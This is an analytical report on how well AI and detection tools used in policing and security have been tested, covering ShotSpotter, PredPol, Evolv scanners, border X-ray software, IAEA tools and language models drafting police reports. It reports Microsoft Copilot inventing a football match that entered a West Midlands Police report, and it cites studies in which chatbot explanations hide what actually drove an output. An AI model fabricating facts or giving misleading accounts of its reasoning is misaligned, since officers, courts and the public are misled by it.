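Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold forecasts of where crime would happen. Kent Police, the first British force to try the software, dropped it after finding it "challenging" to show that it reduced crime. The best-known check of the forecasts themselves is *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), from the US news organisation The Markup. The reporters examined 23,631 forecasts made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime and a small area. The reporters used only forecasts for places police had not patrolled, so a patrol could not have prevented the predicted crime.

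Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. A burglary on a particular block on any given day is rare, so the software could have beaten chance and still had rates this low. A fair test would compare the forecasts with the same number of guesses based on a simple map of past crimes. Even so, a forecast that is wrong more than 99% of the time is of little use to an officer deciding where to go.

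A Plainfield police captain said the department had rarely if ever used the forecasts and had dropped the product. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot alarm, took on its engineers and some of its technology.

### When police records confirm the forecast

Police records measure police activity as well as crime. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but officers patrol the north more and record 40 offences there and 20 in the south. A model fitted to these records will forecast twice as much crime in the north. If commanders respond by moving patrols from the south to the north, next year's records might show 48 offences in the north and 12 in the south. The forecast would then appear correct, or even too low for the north, although each district still had 100 offences.

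This feedback is worst for offences that police discover by looking for them, such as drug possession. Patrols affect burglary records less, because victims usually report the crime, and homicide records least. Developers can therefore reduce the feedback by predicting offences whose records depend less on patrols. West Midlands Police initially left location out of its national models because of the feedback and because location can act as a proxy for residents' ethnicity. It later proposed using location in a firearms model, arguing that the need to protect communities justified the risk.

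Scores for individuals can be self-confirming in the same way. Chicago's list would have looked more accurate if the evaluators had counted arrests for shootings as successes, but officers may have made some of those arrests because they were consulting the list. In Bristol, the sexual exploitation model learned from children whom professionals had already noticed and referred, so it could be good at finding similar children and still miss victims whom professionals tend to overlook. A staff member told Social Finance that girls exploited by criminals did not come up in the system "cause they don't fit".

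Tests for bias can have the same weakness. Setchi and colleagues found similar false positive rates across ethnic groups after allowing for differences such as age and how often each group had the target conviction. But if police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the conviction data reflects that difference, and a test that treats convictions as the truth cannot detect it. The researchers warn that models trained on local police data can reinforce bias, especially for people with no convictions.

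A police force can break part of the feedback loop by running a new model for a year without showing anyone its forecasts. The forecasts then cannot influence where officers go or whom they arrest, although established patrol habits will still shape police records. Comparing the forecasts with hospital admissions for stab wounds or with surveys of crime victims would help correct for this, because neither source depends on where officers patrol.

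## Gunshot alarms, security scanners and inspection tools

Gunshot alarms, weapons scanners and the software that helps inspectors read X-rays or nuclear surveillance video are all meant to detect rare events, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards which alarms were false. A guard can check a scanner's alarm by searching the bag, but an officer who arrives four minutes after a gunshot alarm and finds nothing can't tell whether someone set off a firework or a gunman drove away.

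In June 2023, New York City police responded to 940 alerts from ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot alarm, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. They confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They could not determine what had caused the other 771, so the share of correct alerts depends almost entirely on how one counts those.

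| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|
| All false | 13% (122 of 940) |
| Left out | 72% (122 of 169) |
| All real gunfire | 95% (893 of 940) |

The middle figure would be right only if officers were as likely to reach a conclusion about real alarms as about false ones, and these records cannot show whether they were. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

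### How microphones locate and classify a gunshot

Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one sensor picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. That places it somewhere on a curve between the two sensors. A third sensor adds another curve, and the shot came from where the curves cross. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), ShotSpotter combines these time differences with the angle at which the sound reaches each sensor.

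An algorithm picks out noises that resemble gunfire. An employee at the company's review centre then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. The company allows 60 seconds for this review, and in New York the average time from the bang to the alert was 43 seconds. Fireworks are hard to rule out because their sound is also sudden and carries far. Dense buildings and background noise can also hide real shots, and the company gave this explanation for the shootings it missed in Harlem.

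### Chicago's 50,176 alerts

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million agreement for ShotSpotter in 2018 by reusing a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had put out to tender. Chicago extended the agreement in December 2020, eight months before its inspector general reported on what the alerts had led to.

Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 gunshot alerts. The city had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The second figure is fairer because the first counts every alert without a recorded outcome as a failure.

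Both percentages are only rough measures of accuracy. The inspector general counted up to 8,379 alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, so two alerts for one shooting could count as a success and a failure. On the other hand, some of the 4,556 reports were for illegal gun possession, which officers can discover even if nobody has fired a shot.

Officers recorded stopping someone after 1,056 of the alerts, or 2.1%, and recovered at least one gun after 152 of these. Some officers also mentioned the general frequency of alerts in an area when they explained a stop, so false alarms can affect how police treat people even when no alarm has just sounded.

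SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. The company put its false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers over four years, citing the firm Edgeworth Analytics. It also claimed that the system had alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911, the US emergency number.

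An unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false, as SoundThinking says, but if an alert counts as proof of gunfire, every alert is correct by definition. The 0.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with New York's records, in which officers judged 5% of one month's alerts unfounded. Such counts include a false alarm only if someone establishes that there was no shot, which police can rarely do.

### New York's contract score

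New York's police had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023. Their contract required a score of at least 90%, which the company and the police calculated as follows:

Score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms raise this score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts, all of them false, the score would have been 90%.

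The formula also mixes confirmed and unconfirmed events, because police had confirmed all the missed and dismissed shootings but only a minority of the alerts. In July 2022 Manhattan had 95 alerts and 18 missed or dismissed shootings, for a score of 84%. Across the city that month, 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings. If the same share applied in Manhattan, ShotSpotter alerted police to 19 of 37 confirmed shootings, or about half. The system performed worst in Manhattan, so the result was probably better in other boroughs.

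The New York City Comptroller examined ShotSpotter alerts from eight months in 2022 and 2023 and found that between 8% and 20% were confirmed as shootings. In June 2023, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts that they could not confirm or that proved unfounded. They responded to alerts 98 seconds faster on average than to 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. The police argued that the system saved more time than that, because people may wait several minutes before calling 911.

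Nobody had called 911 about 33 of that month's 122 confirmed shootings. These 33 are the clearest measure of what the system added, and it issued about 28 alerts for each one. Faster arrival may also have helped victims in the other 89.

In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) listed reasons officers might find nothing after real gunfire. For example, revolvers do not eject casings, some people shoot from cars or pick up the casings, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also cited a police estimate that 75 to 80% of gunfire goes unreported to 911.

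Estimates of how much gunfire goes unreported can be circular. A Brookings Institution study cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that only 12.4% of gunfire in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call, but it used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire. If many ShotSpotter alerts are false, the estimate of unreported gunfire is too high.

The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it said anyone would recognise as gunshots. Since the company chose the recordings, they don't show whether most unconfirmed alerts are gunshots. An independent team could listen to a random sample instead. Better still, police could safely fire guns and set off fireworks without telling the company's reviewers when, which would measure missed shots and false alarms.

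The comptroller, Brad Lander, advised the police not to renew the contract at the end of 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The police rejected this advice, saying that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public and that an evaluation before renewal was not feasible. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. According to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*, Lander also suggested cutting the fee if, for example, more than half of alerts were not linked to a confirmed shooting. That clause would have reduced the fee in all eight months.

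### Gunshot detection in 2026

Research has not found that gunshot detection reliably reduces crime. The Chicago inspector general cited a study of 68 large US counties from 1999 to 2016, which found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) quotes a 2026 review that reached a similar conclusion. Most of this research concerns ShotSpotter, but Phoenix uses a rival product, FireFLY.

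The Phoenix city council voted 8–1 on 2 December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on five more years of FireFLY. The police department found in its own evaluation that response times in the areas covered had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. A police commander said crime there had also fallen, but acknowledged that the drop couldn't be credited to the sensors because too many other things had changed. Arizona State University found "preliminary support" for the sensors in a limited 2021 study and called for a more rigorous evaluation.

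Other cities are divided. Detroit's council voted five to four to renew ShotSpotter, at a cost of $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the system was still running in August after its contract had expired (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026).

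Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 but may soon buy a replacement. In a November 2026 referendum, voters overwhelmingly supported a return to gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city also plans a pilot, which could include a test with known gunshots. A test of that kind would have settled much of the argument over ShotSpotter.

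### Evolv's scanners in the New York subway

A weapons scanner's alarm is much easier to check, because officers can search the person on the spot. In summer 2024, New York police tried scanners made by the US company Evolv at 20 subway stations over 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%. At that rate, screening 10,000 passengers would produce about 430 false alarms.

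In a month-long test in the New York City subway, AI weapons scanners found 12 knives and no guns. Police would not say whether the knives were illegal weapons or permitted tools such as pocket knives (Insurance Journal, *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test*, 2024). Depending on how many were illegal, between 0% and about 9% of the alarms were correct.

The pilot could not show how well the scanners detect guns. Even if one passenger in 2,000 carried a gun, a perfect scanner would find none in about a quarter of trials this size. Armed passengers may also have refused the search or used another entrance. Officers could have tested detection directly by carrying unloaded guns through the scanners.

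The police released the results in a four-sentence statement that did not give the number of refusals, the length of each search or the number of officers needed. Without these details, another city can't use the pilot to estimate what the scanners would cost to run.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against Evolv for allegedly making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, including in schools. The FTC's complaint, as quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, alleged that the scanners detect only metal, although Evolv had insisted that its product was not a metal detector.

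Evolv agreed to a court order that bans unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI and lets some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* settled the case, so the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ban should make Evolv's advertising more reliable, but a buyer still needs to test the scanner on its own visitors and their belongings.

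### The TSA's behaviour detection programme

Long before AI was common, agencies used screening methods they had not yet validated. From fiscal year 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) placed officers in airports to look for passengers whose behaviour or appearance suggested a threat. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the TSA had deployed this programme, called SPOT, nationwide without first validating its scientific basis. According to GAO's 2011 testimony *Aviation Security*, the TSA said it had done so because it needed to respond to potential security threats.

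By November 2013 the TSA had spent about $900 million on its behaviour detection programme but still lacked scientifically validated evidence that the behaviours could identify dangerous passengers. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) recommended limiting the programme's funding. Under its plan, the TSA would have needed another three years to start reporting on effectiveness, about nine years after deployment began.

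The urgency was understandable so soon after the attacks of 2001. But terrorists are so rare among airline passengers that daily screening was unlikely to show whether the method worked. The TSA needed a separate test, and could have run one at a few airports before expanding the programme.

### AI for cargo and vehicle X-rays

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) X-rays vehicles and cargo at the border, and wants software to help its officers search the images for drugs, weapons and other contraband. One kind of algorithm looks for known threats, such as the outline of a gun. Another learns what ordinary vehicles and loads look like and marks anything unusual. The second kind can catch contraband it hasn't been trained to recognise, but may also flag an innocent load that is packed oddly. *Statement of Work (SOW) for Non-Intrusive Inspection (NII) Anomaly Detection Algorithm (ADA)* (2025)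 sets out CBP's requirements for the second kind.

Very few test results are public. Workshop slides from Sandia, a US national laboratory, include a supplier's figures for how well software detected guns in staged cargo images. It found 14 of 15 guns across four scanners and raised one false alarm. With so few guns, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. Guns in staged images may also be easier to detect than guns in loads that smugglers prepare.

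Sandia considered its own anomaly detection algorithm for one scanner complete by about March 2022, and wrote that AI techniques were "now far more advanced than what CBP needs". But CBP later told FedScoop that it was still working with suppliers to move algorithms from testing to operational readiness. In April 2026 CBP again asked industry for tools to read X-ray images, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*. The delay may mean the algorithms performed worse on real traffic, or just that CBP had trouble connecting them to its scanners.

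CBP may also find it hard to tell whether the software helps. According to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025), CBP had not defined key performance measures for its new scanning systems, so it has no good baseline for judging an algorithm added to them.

Border officers are well placed to produce this evidence because they can open a vehicle and see what is inside. Searching flagged vehicles would reveal the false positives. To find missed cases, CBP would also have to search a random sample of vehicles the software had cleared, or send through test vehicles with hidden contraband.

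Testing before approval can still be inadequate. In 2020 the TSA began field-testing scanners similar to medical CT machines to screen small air parcels for explosives. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* review found that the TSA had not followed key practices for designing and evaluating the test, so the agency could not ensure that the scanners met its detection standards. GAO recommended further testing or analysis before approval.

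### Video, satellite images and documents in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons. Its inspectors examine spent reactor fuel, review surveillance footage, and compare what countries declare with satellite images and published information. AI could help with all of these tasks, but real diversions are so rare that developers have almost no examples to train or test it on.

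In video review, saving time is different from finding what matters. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, developed a tool that picks out the events an inspector should watch, and is now introducing it for Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, rather than for the IAEA. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cuts the events that people must review by 98% while still finding everything that matters.

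The 98% measures only time saved. If a camera recorded 10,000 events and five were suspicious, a tool that discarded 98% of the events at random would save just as much time but have about a 90% chance of missing all five. The more important claim, that the tool misses nothing, comes from its developer, which is part of the European Commission, as is the inspectorate. Euratom could ask outsiders to stage suspicious movements in front of cameras at a nuclear site and publish how many the tool found.

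The IAEA's experts have been fairly cautious about AI. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) reported problems with accuracy and false alarms in video review and spent-fuel checks. For spent fuel, AI sometimes matched traditional instruments, but not well enough to work autonomously. In January 2025 the agency was still asking outside specialists how AI might help, at a meeting described in its *Emerging Technologies Workshop*.

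According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), the agency already uses machine learning to sort satellite images and published documents. The software helps analysts look for nuclear activities that a country has not declared. Fake satellite images are one risk, because software trained on genuine pictures may not recognise them as false.

### The claims about Palantir and Iran

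On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*, an article republished by TRANSCEND Media Service, alleged that the case against Iran came from Mosaic, an AI platform made by the US company Palantir. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) also claimed that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the 2025 strikes.

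There is some evidence that the IAEA used Palantir software. ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025), a partisan account, cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that a Palantir tool called Mosaic was "the analytical core" of the agency's work in Iran. The IAEA also used the name MOSAIC for its own programme to modernise safeguards computer systems, completed in 2018. The shared name may have caused confusion, although the programme could have included Palantir software.

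Using a tool to organise information is very different from using it to decide whether a country has broken the rules. According to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, the IAEA report behind the Board's finding cited unanswered questions about Iran's past activities, discrepancies in its accounts of nuclear material and its failure to give credible explanations. Inspectors can establish all of these without predictive software. Iran's claim that the report was politically motivated is not evidence that an algorithm produced it.

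The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has denied that the agency blindly follows an AI platform. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi*, a machine-generated summary of a meeting, he said that AI helps filter and order information, while inspectors' work and cross-checked evidence determine the conclusions. The claim that Palantir's software produced the finding remains unproven. But a filter can still influence a conclusion if it ranks an important document so low that nobody reads it, so the IAEA would need to measure how often that happens.

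## Chatbots and transcription in police work

Police officers use general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, to draft reports, turn interviews into statements, prepare case files and look up facts. Unlike a gunshot alarm, which does one job, officers can try a general-purpose model on any task they can describe in words. A force that tests a model on 500 burglary summaries learns little about how well it would summarise a child's account of abuse, a task an officer could give it the next day.

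The output is also hard to assess. A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out that a witness was unsure. As with other AI services, the supplier may also change the model after the test, perhaps without the force noticing.

### The argument for a pause

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that police should stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers know how to test it on police tasks. They contrast it with "narrow" AI, which is built for a single job such as matching faces or predicting reoffending. To build a narrow tool, developers must define the task, collect examples with known answers and count the errors. Relins and Birks acknowledge that developers may do this badly, but someone else can test the tool again. With a general-purpose model, a force can start a new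 use just by writing a prompt.

Relins and Birks say that open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness. A useful summary has to be true, complete, fairly framed and relevant to the decision, and people disagree about how much each of these matters. Relins and Birks cite an experiment in which much of the AI-written computer code that passed automatic tests was still unfit for use.

Bias is harder to measure in written text than in face matching. Testers can compare a face-matching tool's error rates for Black and white people, but a summary may be biased in its choice of words, for example by calling one person "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour. Bai and colleagues found that models that had passed standard bias tests still associated race with crime and weapons when tested indirectly.

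An officer can ask a chatbot why it rated a case as high risk and get a fluent answer. Relins and Birks cite studies showing that such explanations often leave out what determined the output. The officer therefore cannot know whether the stated reason is the real one.

On accountability, they argue that someone reviewing a face match can add information the software lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison that day. Someone reviewing a summary is checking the same work the AI did, and can find an omission only by going back to the original file. A proper check takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. They also say that fluent text is hard to resist, citing experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in which techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments tested political persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence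 about police summaries.

Parts of this argument go too far. Testers can measure some kinds of bias by changing only the ethnicity in a set of case files and comparing the summaries. A force can also measure how often a tool is wrong without being able to explain why, although a defendant may still need the explanation. Relins and Birks call the evidence that would end the pause "a concrete and achievable standard", so they evidently think useful measurement is possible.

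Their argument about timing is more convincing. A tool is hard to withdraw once staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings from it, and new uses appear much faster than anyone can test them. They therefore want the evidence before a tool is adopted, with an independent regulator deciding when that evidence is good enough.

### Measuring a fixed task such as transcription

An obvious reply is that police can restrict a general-purpose model to one job. Transcription has a right answer, at least where the recording is clear, and a standard measure:

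Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Relins and Birks anticipate this reply. They say that whether AI counts as narrow or general-purpose must depend on the model, "not the wrapper", so a product built on a general-purpose model is general-purpose however limited its task appears. The same applies to a longer process that uses such a model for only one step, because an error in that step can affect everything after it.

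This rule is sensible for deciding which tools need extra scrutiny, but it doesn't make transcription errors harder to count. A force can limit the tool to transcription, record the model version and repeat the same test after every update. It can also report results separately for noisy recordings, strong accents and different languages. The reply therefore works for transcription, but less well for summaries or risk assessments.

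Even transcription tools should not be judged by word error rate alone. If a 1,000-word transcript is perfect except that "I did not hit him" has become "I did hit him", its error rate is only 0.1%. A police test should also count errors that change the meaning and lines given to the wrong speaker.

New Zealand's police abandoned an AI trial and later restarted it. The problems included misuse, unapproved models and a reported 45% error figure for Māori and Pacific languages. If that figure means 45% of words were wrong, the transcripts would be almost useless, but if it means 45% of sentences had at least one mistake, the software could be fairly good. A word error rate of 5.7% would put a mistake in about 44% of ten-word sentences if errors were independent. A combined figure can also hide large differences between languages, so police would need a separate result for each language they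 plan to use.

Police sometimes deploy even narrow tools without measuring their accuracy in the field. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) describe KnifeHunter, a tool they built that compares a photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue of 543 types. In their tests, it scored 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations. The score reflects how high the software ranks pictures of the right knife, not the share of knives it identifies correctly. Forces across the UK have used KnifeHunter, including in a national knife-crime campaign, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

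### AI video models on British police footage

In the same study, published in November 2026, Mustafa and Husain tested four AI systems on body-camera footage. They say no earlier published work had evaluated models that analyse the video itself rather than just the sound. The 27 recordings came from 16 UK forces and totalled 118 minutes.

Each system had to list events such as handcuffing, Taser use or a roadside search, with the time of each. It also had to transcribe the speech and label each line as spoken by an officer, a member of the public or someone else. Another AI model then judged whether the recording supported each reported event. Two people checked 100 of these events without seeing the judging model's answers, which matched their final decisions on 96.

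| System | Word error rate | Lines with wrong or missing speaker | Reported events the footage did not support | Event score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own system | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% | 49.7 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. An event counted as correct only if the system gave it the right type and it overlapped sufficiently in time with one that human annotators had marked. Mislabelling or mistiming an event that did appear in the footage could therefore lower the score.

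The best system got about one word in 18 wrong, but it attributed more than a quarter of the lines to the wrong speaker or missed them entirely. In a police record, a misattributed line could make it appear that one person made another person's threat. About one in seven of the events it reported lacked adequate support in the footage.

The researchers also counted duplicates, uncertain cases and partly supported events as unsupported, so not all of these were inventions. Of the 25 events that the human checkers put in this category, only 15 were plainly unsupported. But the judge accepted one of the 25 as genuine. With so few cases, the judge could plausibly be missing as many as one in five unsupported events.

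The rates may not hold for ordinary police work. News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, which mostly showed serious or high-profile incidents, and some had been edited. Routine encounters might be easier. The hosted models' training data may also have included the footage or news reports about it, which could have improved their results. The researchers ran each system only once, so the small gap between their own system and Gemini is weak evidence that theirs is better.

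Noise seems to be a bigger problem than the choice between the two systems. On the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, the F1 score fell to 49.7 for the researchers' system and 44.9 for Gemini. Three recordings are too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop is worrying because disputes about police conduct often involve noisy confrontations.

Each system took less than 39 seconds to process a minute of footage. The researchers recommend human checks against the recording for every output that police use. They did not measure how long these checks take, so the study can't show whether the software would save time overall. Police have not used the researchers' video system.

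The study also answers part of Relins and Birks's argument about accuracy. An evaluator can break a description into separate claims and check each one against the recording. But the study covered only 16 types of event and did not test whether a full written account would give a fair impression of what happened.

### AI-drafted police reports in the United States

American police already use AI to write first drafts of reports. The best-known product is Draft One, launched in April 2024 by Axon, the main US supplier of body cameras. It transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person account. The officer fills in some blanks, corrects mistakes and signs the report as truthful. A prosecutor or judge may later rely on it.

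Because the draft comes from audio, it can miss anything that makes no distinctive sound. If a suspect silently drops a knife, the officer has to remember to add that. The draft may also influence what the officer remembers.

The evidence that such tools save time is mixed. SmarterArticles' *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026), a blog post, cites Axon's figures of about 600 departments, 600,000 reports and 300,000 hours saved, or half an hour per report. The estimate of time saved comes from surveys of Axon's customers. These may miss departments that disliked the tool and stopped using it, and officers may misjudge how long a report would have taken without it.

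Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial of a tool that drafted reports from body-camera audio, which found no change in the time officers took to complete them. This is better evidence than a customer survey because random assignment makes it unlikely that the officers using AI had easier reports to write. One trial can't rule out savings from newer software or in other departments, but it shows that a quick first draft doesn't always mean a quicker report. Checking the draft can easily use up the time saved. For example, listening to the whole recording of a 20-minute encounter would take two thirds of the half-hour saving that Axon's figures suggest.

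There is much less evidence on accuracy. According to Mustafa and Husain, researchers had judged these audio tools by how many officers adopted them and how much time they saved, but had not checked whether the output matched the recording. Two US departments also routinely used a system for analysing body-camera audio without assessing its accuracy. The error rates from the British footage don't show how accurate these tools are, because they come from different models doing a different task.

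A department could measure accuracy by assigning similar incidents at random to officers writing with and without AI. Independent reviewers would compare the signed reports with the footage and count false statements and important omissions. They would check signed reports rather than AI drafts because officers may correct many of the software's errors. The group writing without AI is needed for comparison because those reports contain mistakes too.

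### The football match that Copilot invented

West Midlands Police used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to look up facts, and false information it generated ended up in an official report. The case concerned a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, scheduled for 6 November 2025 in Birmingham.

The force initially planned for Maccabi's fans to attend, but changed its mind after speaking to Dutch police on 1 October about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam the previous year. On 16 October Birmingham's safety advisory group for sports grounds confirmed its advice that visiting fans should receive no tickets.

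The advice drew strong public criticism, and the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that members could reconsider the matter on 24 October. The report said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place.

Cooke (2026), who heads the police inspectorate, traced the error for the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. Cooke wrote that one interviewee had told inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search. The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a convincing falsehood from a model.

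The invented match appeared in the written report eight days after the group first advised the ban, and the police had not mentioned it at the meeting on 16 October. It therefore probably did not cause the original decision, contrary to some accounts, although Cooke thought the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind. The invented match could also have affected the group's decision when it reconsidered the ban.

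The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says MPs had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated this inaccurate information to the safety group and to the committee. The Amsterdam claims mattered more than the invented match because the force's view of the disorder there was the "tipping point" for recommending the ban.

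Not every error came from AI. The police report put the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that it was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. This may have been an ordinary misunderstanding, but nobody can check because the meeting wasn't recorded and the West Midlands officer had thrown away his handwritten notes.

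The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he first blamed a Google search for the invented match. On 14 January 2026, the day Cooke's findings came out, he wrote to MPs to apologise and admit that the match had come from Copilot. He later stepped down, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. On 19 January the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, announced an investigation.

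Looking up Maccabi's past fixtures would have exposed the error. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. He also found that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. Officers who already expected trouble from the fans had less reason to question a claim that supported that expectation.

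These errors don't show how often Copilot invents facts, because nobody counted the searches it got right. Better testing might have made little difference, since an officer can look up almost anything and no test covers every question. The simpler safeguards of labelling every statement that came from AI and requiring an original source for it would probably have worked better. If Guildford's denial was an honest mistake, even the head of the force could not tell which parts of the report came from a chatbot.

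### The pause on court statements

In June 2026 Alex Murray, head of Police.AI, the police chiefs' new national centre for AI in policing, said it had told several forces not to use AI to write court statements or similar documents for the time being, because the results might be unreliable. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes an order to forces across England and Wales. But other accounts describe the centre intervening in some cases, so the order probably didn't apply to every force.

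The forces concerned had started using commercial AI tools before anyone had completed a full assessment. VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* reports that the forces were using the tools to turn officer interviews into court statements and to prepare documents for disclosure, when prosecutors share relevant material with the defence. An AI error in a disclosure document could hide evidence that would help the defendant.

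Murray said that AI in criminal justice should be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt". The phrase conveys how seriously police should take mistakes, but testers can't apply it as a standard because it describes how sure a court must be of someone's guilt after considering all the evidence. Testers need to know how many statements may contain a serious error. Even if reviewers checked 300 AI-drafted statements and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

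According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, Murray knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but defence lawyers may not know that a statement came from AI, and an error can influence a case without making it collapse.

The pause still appears to be in place. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) described it as current in late August, and it seems that no one has announced its end since. Many other uses of AI fall outside it. Relins and Birks warn that a summary that seems low-stakes can become important later, for example when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

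In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in September, a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the most powerful statement possible. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline and told the chatbot that the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*).

The judges called this "deplorable" and said that no criminal case should rely on a statement prepared in this way. But they did not reduce the offender's 44-month sentence for this reason. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied only on facts the victim had actually described, such as the offender's balaclava. A test of Copilot's accuracy would not have prevented this misuse, because the chatbot was following the officer's instructions and the facts the judge used were genuine. A saved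 record of the officer's prompts would have made the misuse much easier to detect.

A Derbyshire police detective is under criminal investigation over claims that they told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, and as of late August the detective had not been charged. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer, possibly the same person, for alleged gross misconduct.

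Police.AI is meanwhile developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, which are meant to reduce workloads and speed up charging decisions. It planned to begin pilots in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. The centre told forces to wait for proper assessments, but it will have an interest in the success of these products, so its tests of them would not count as independent evaluation. Publishing an outside team's results from the pilots before the rollout would show whether the tools meet the standard Murray set for others.

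## AI tools inside intelligence agencies

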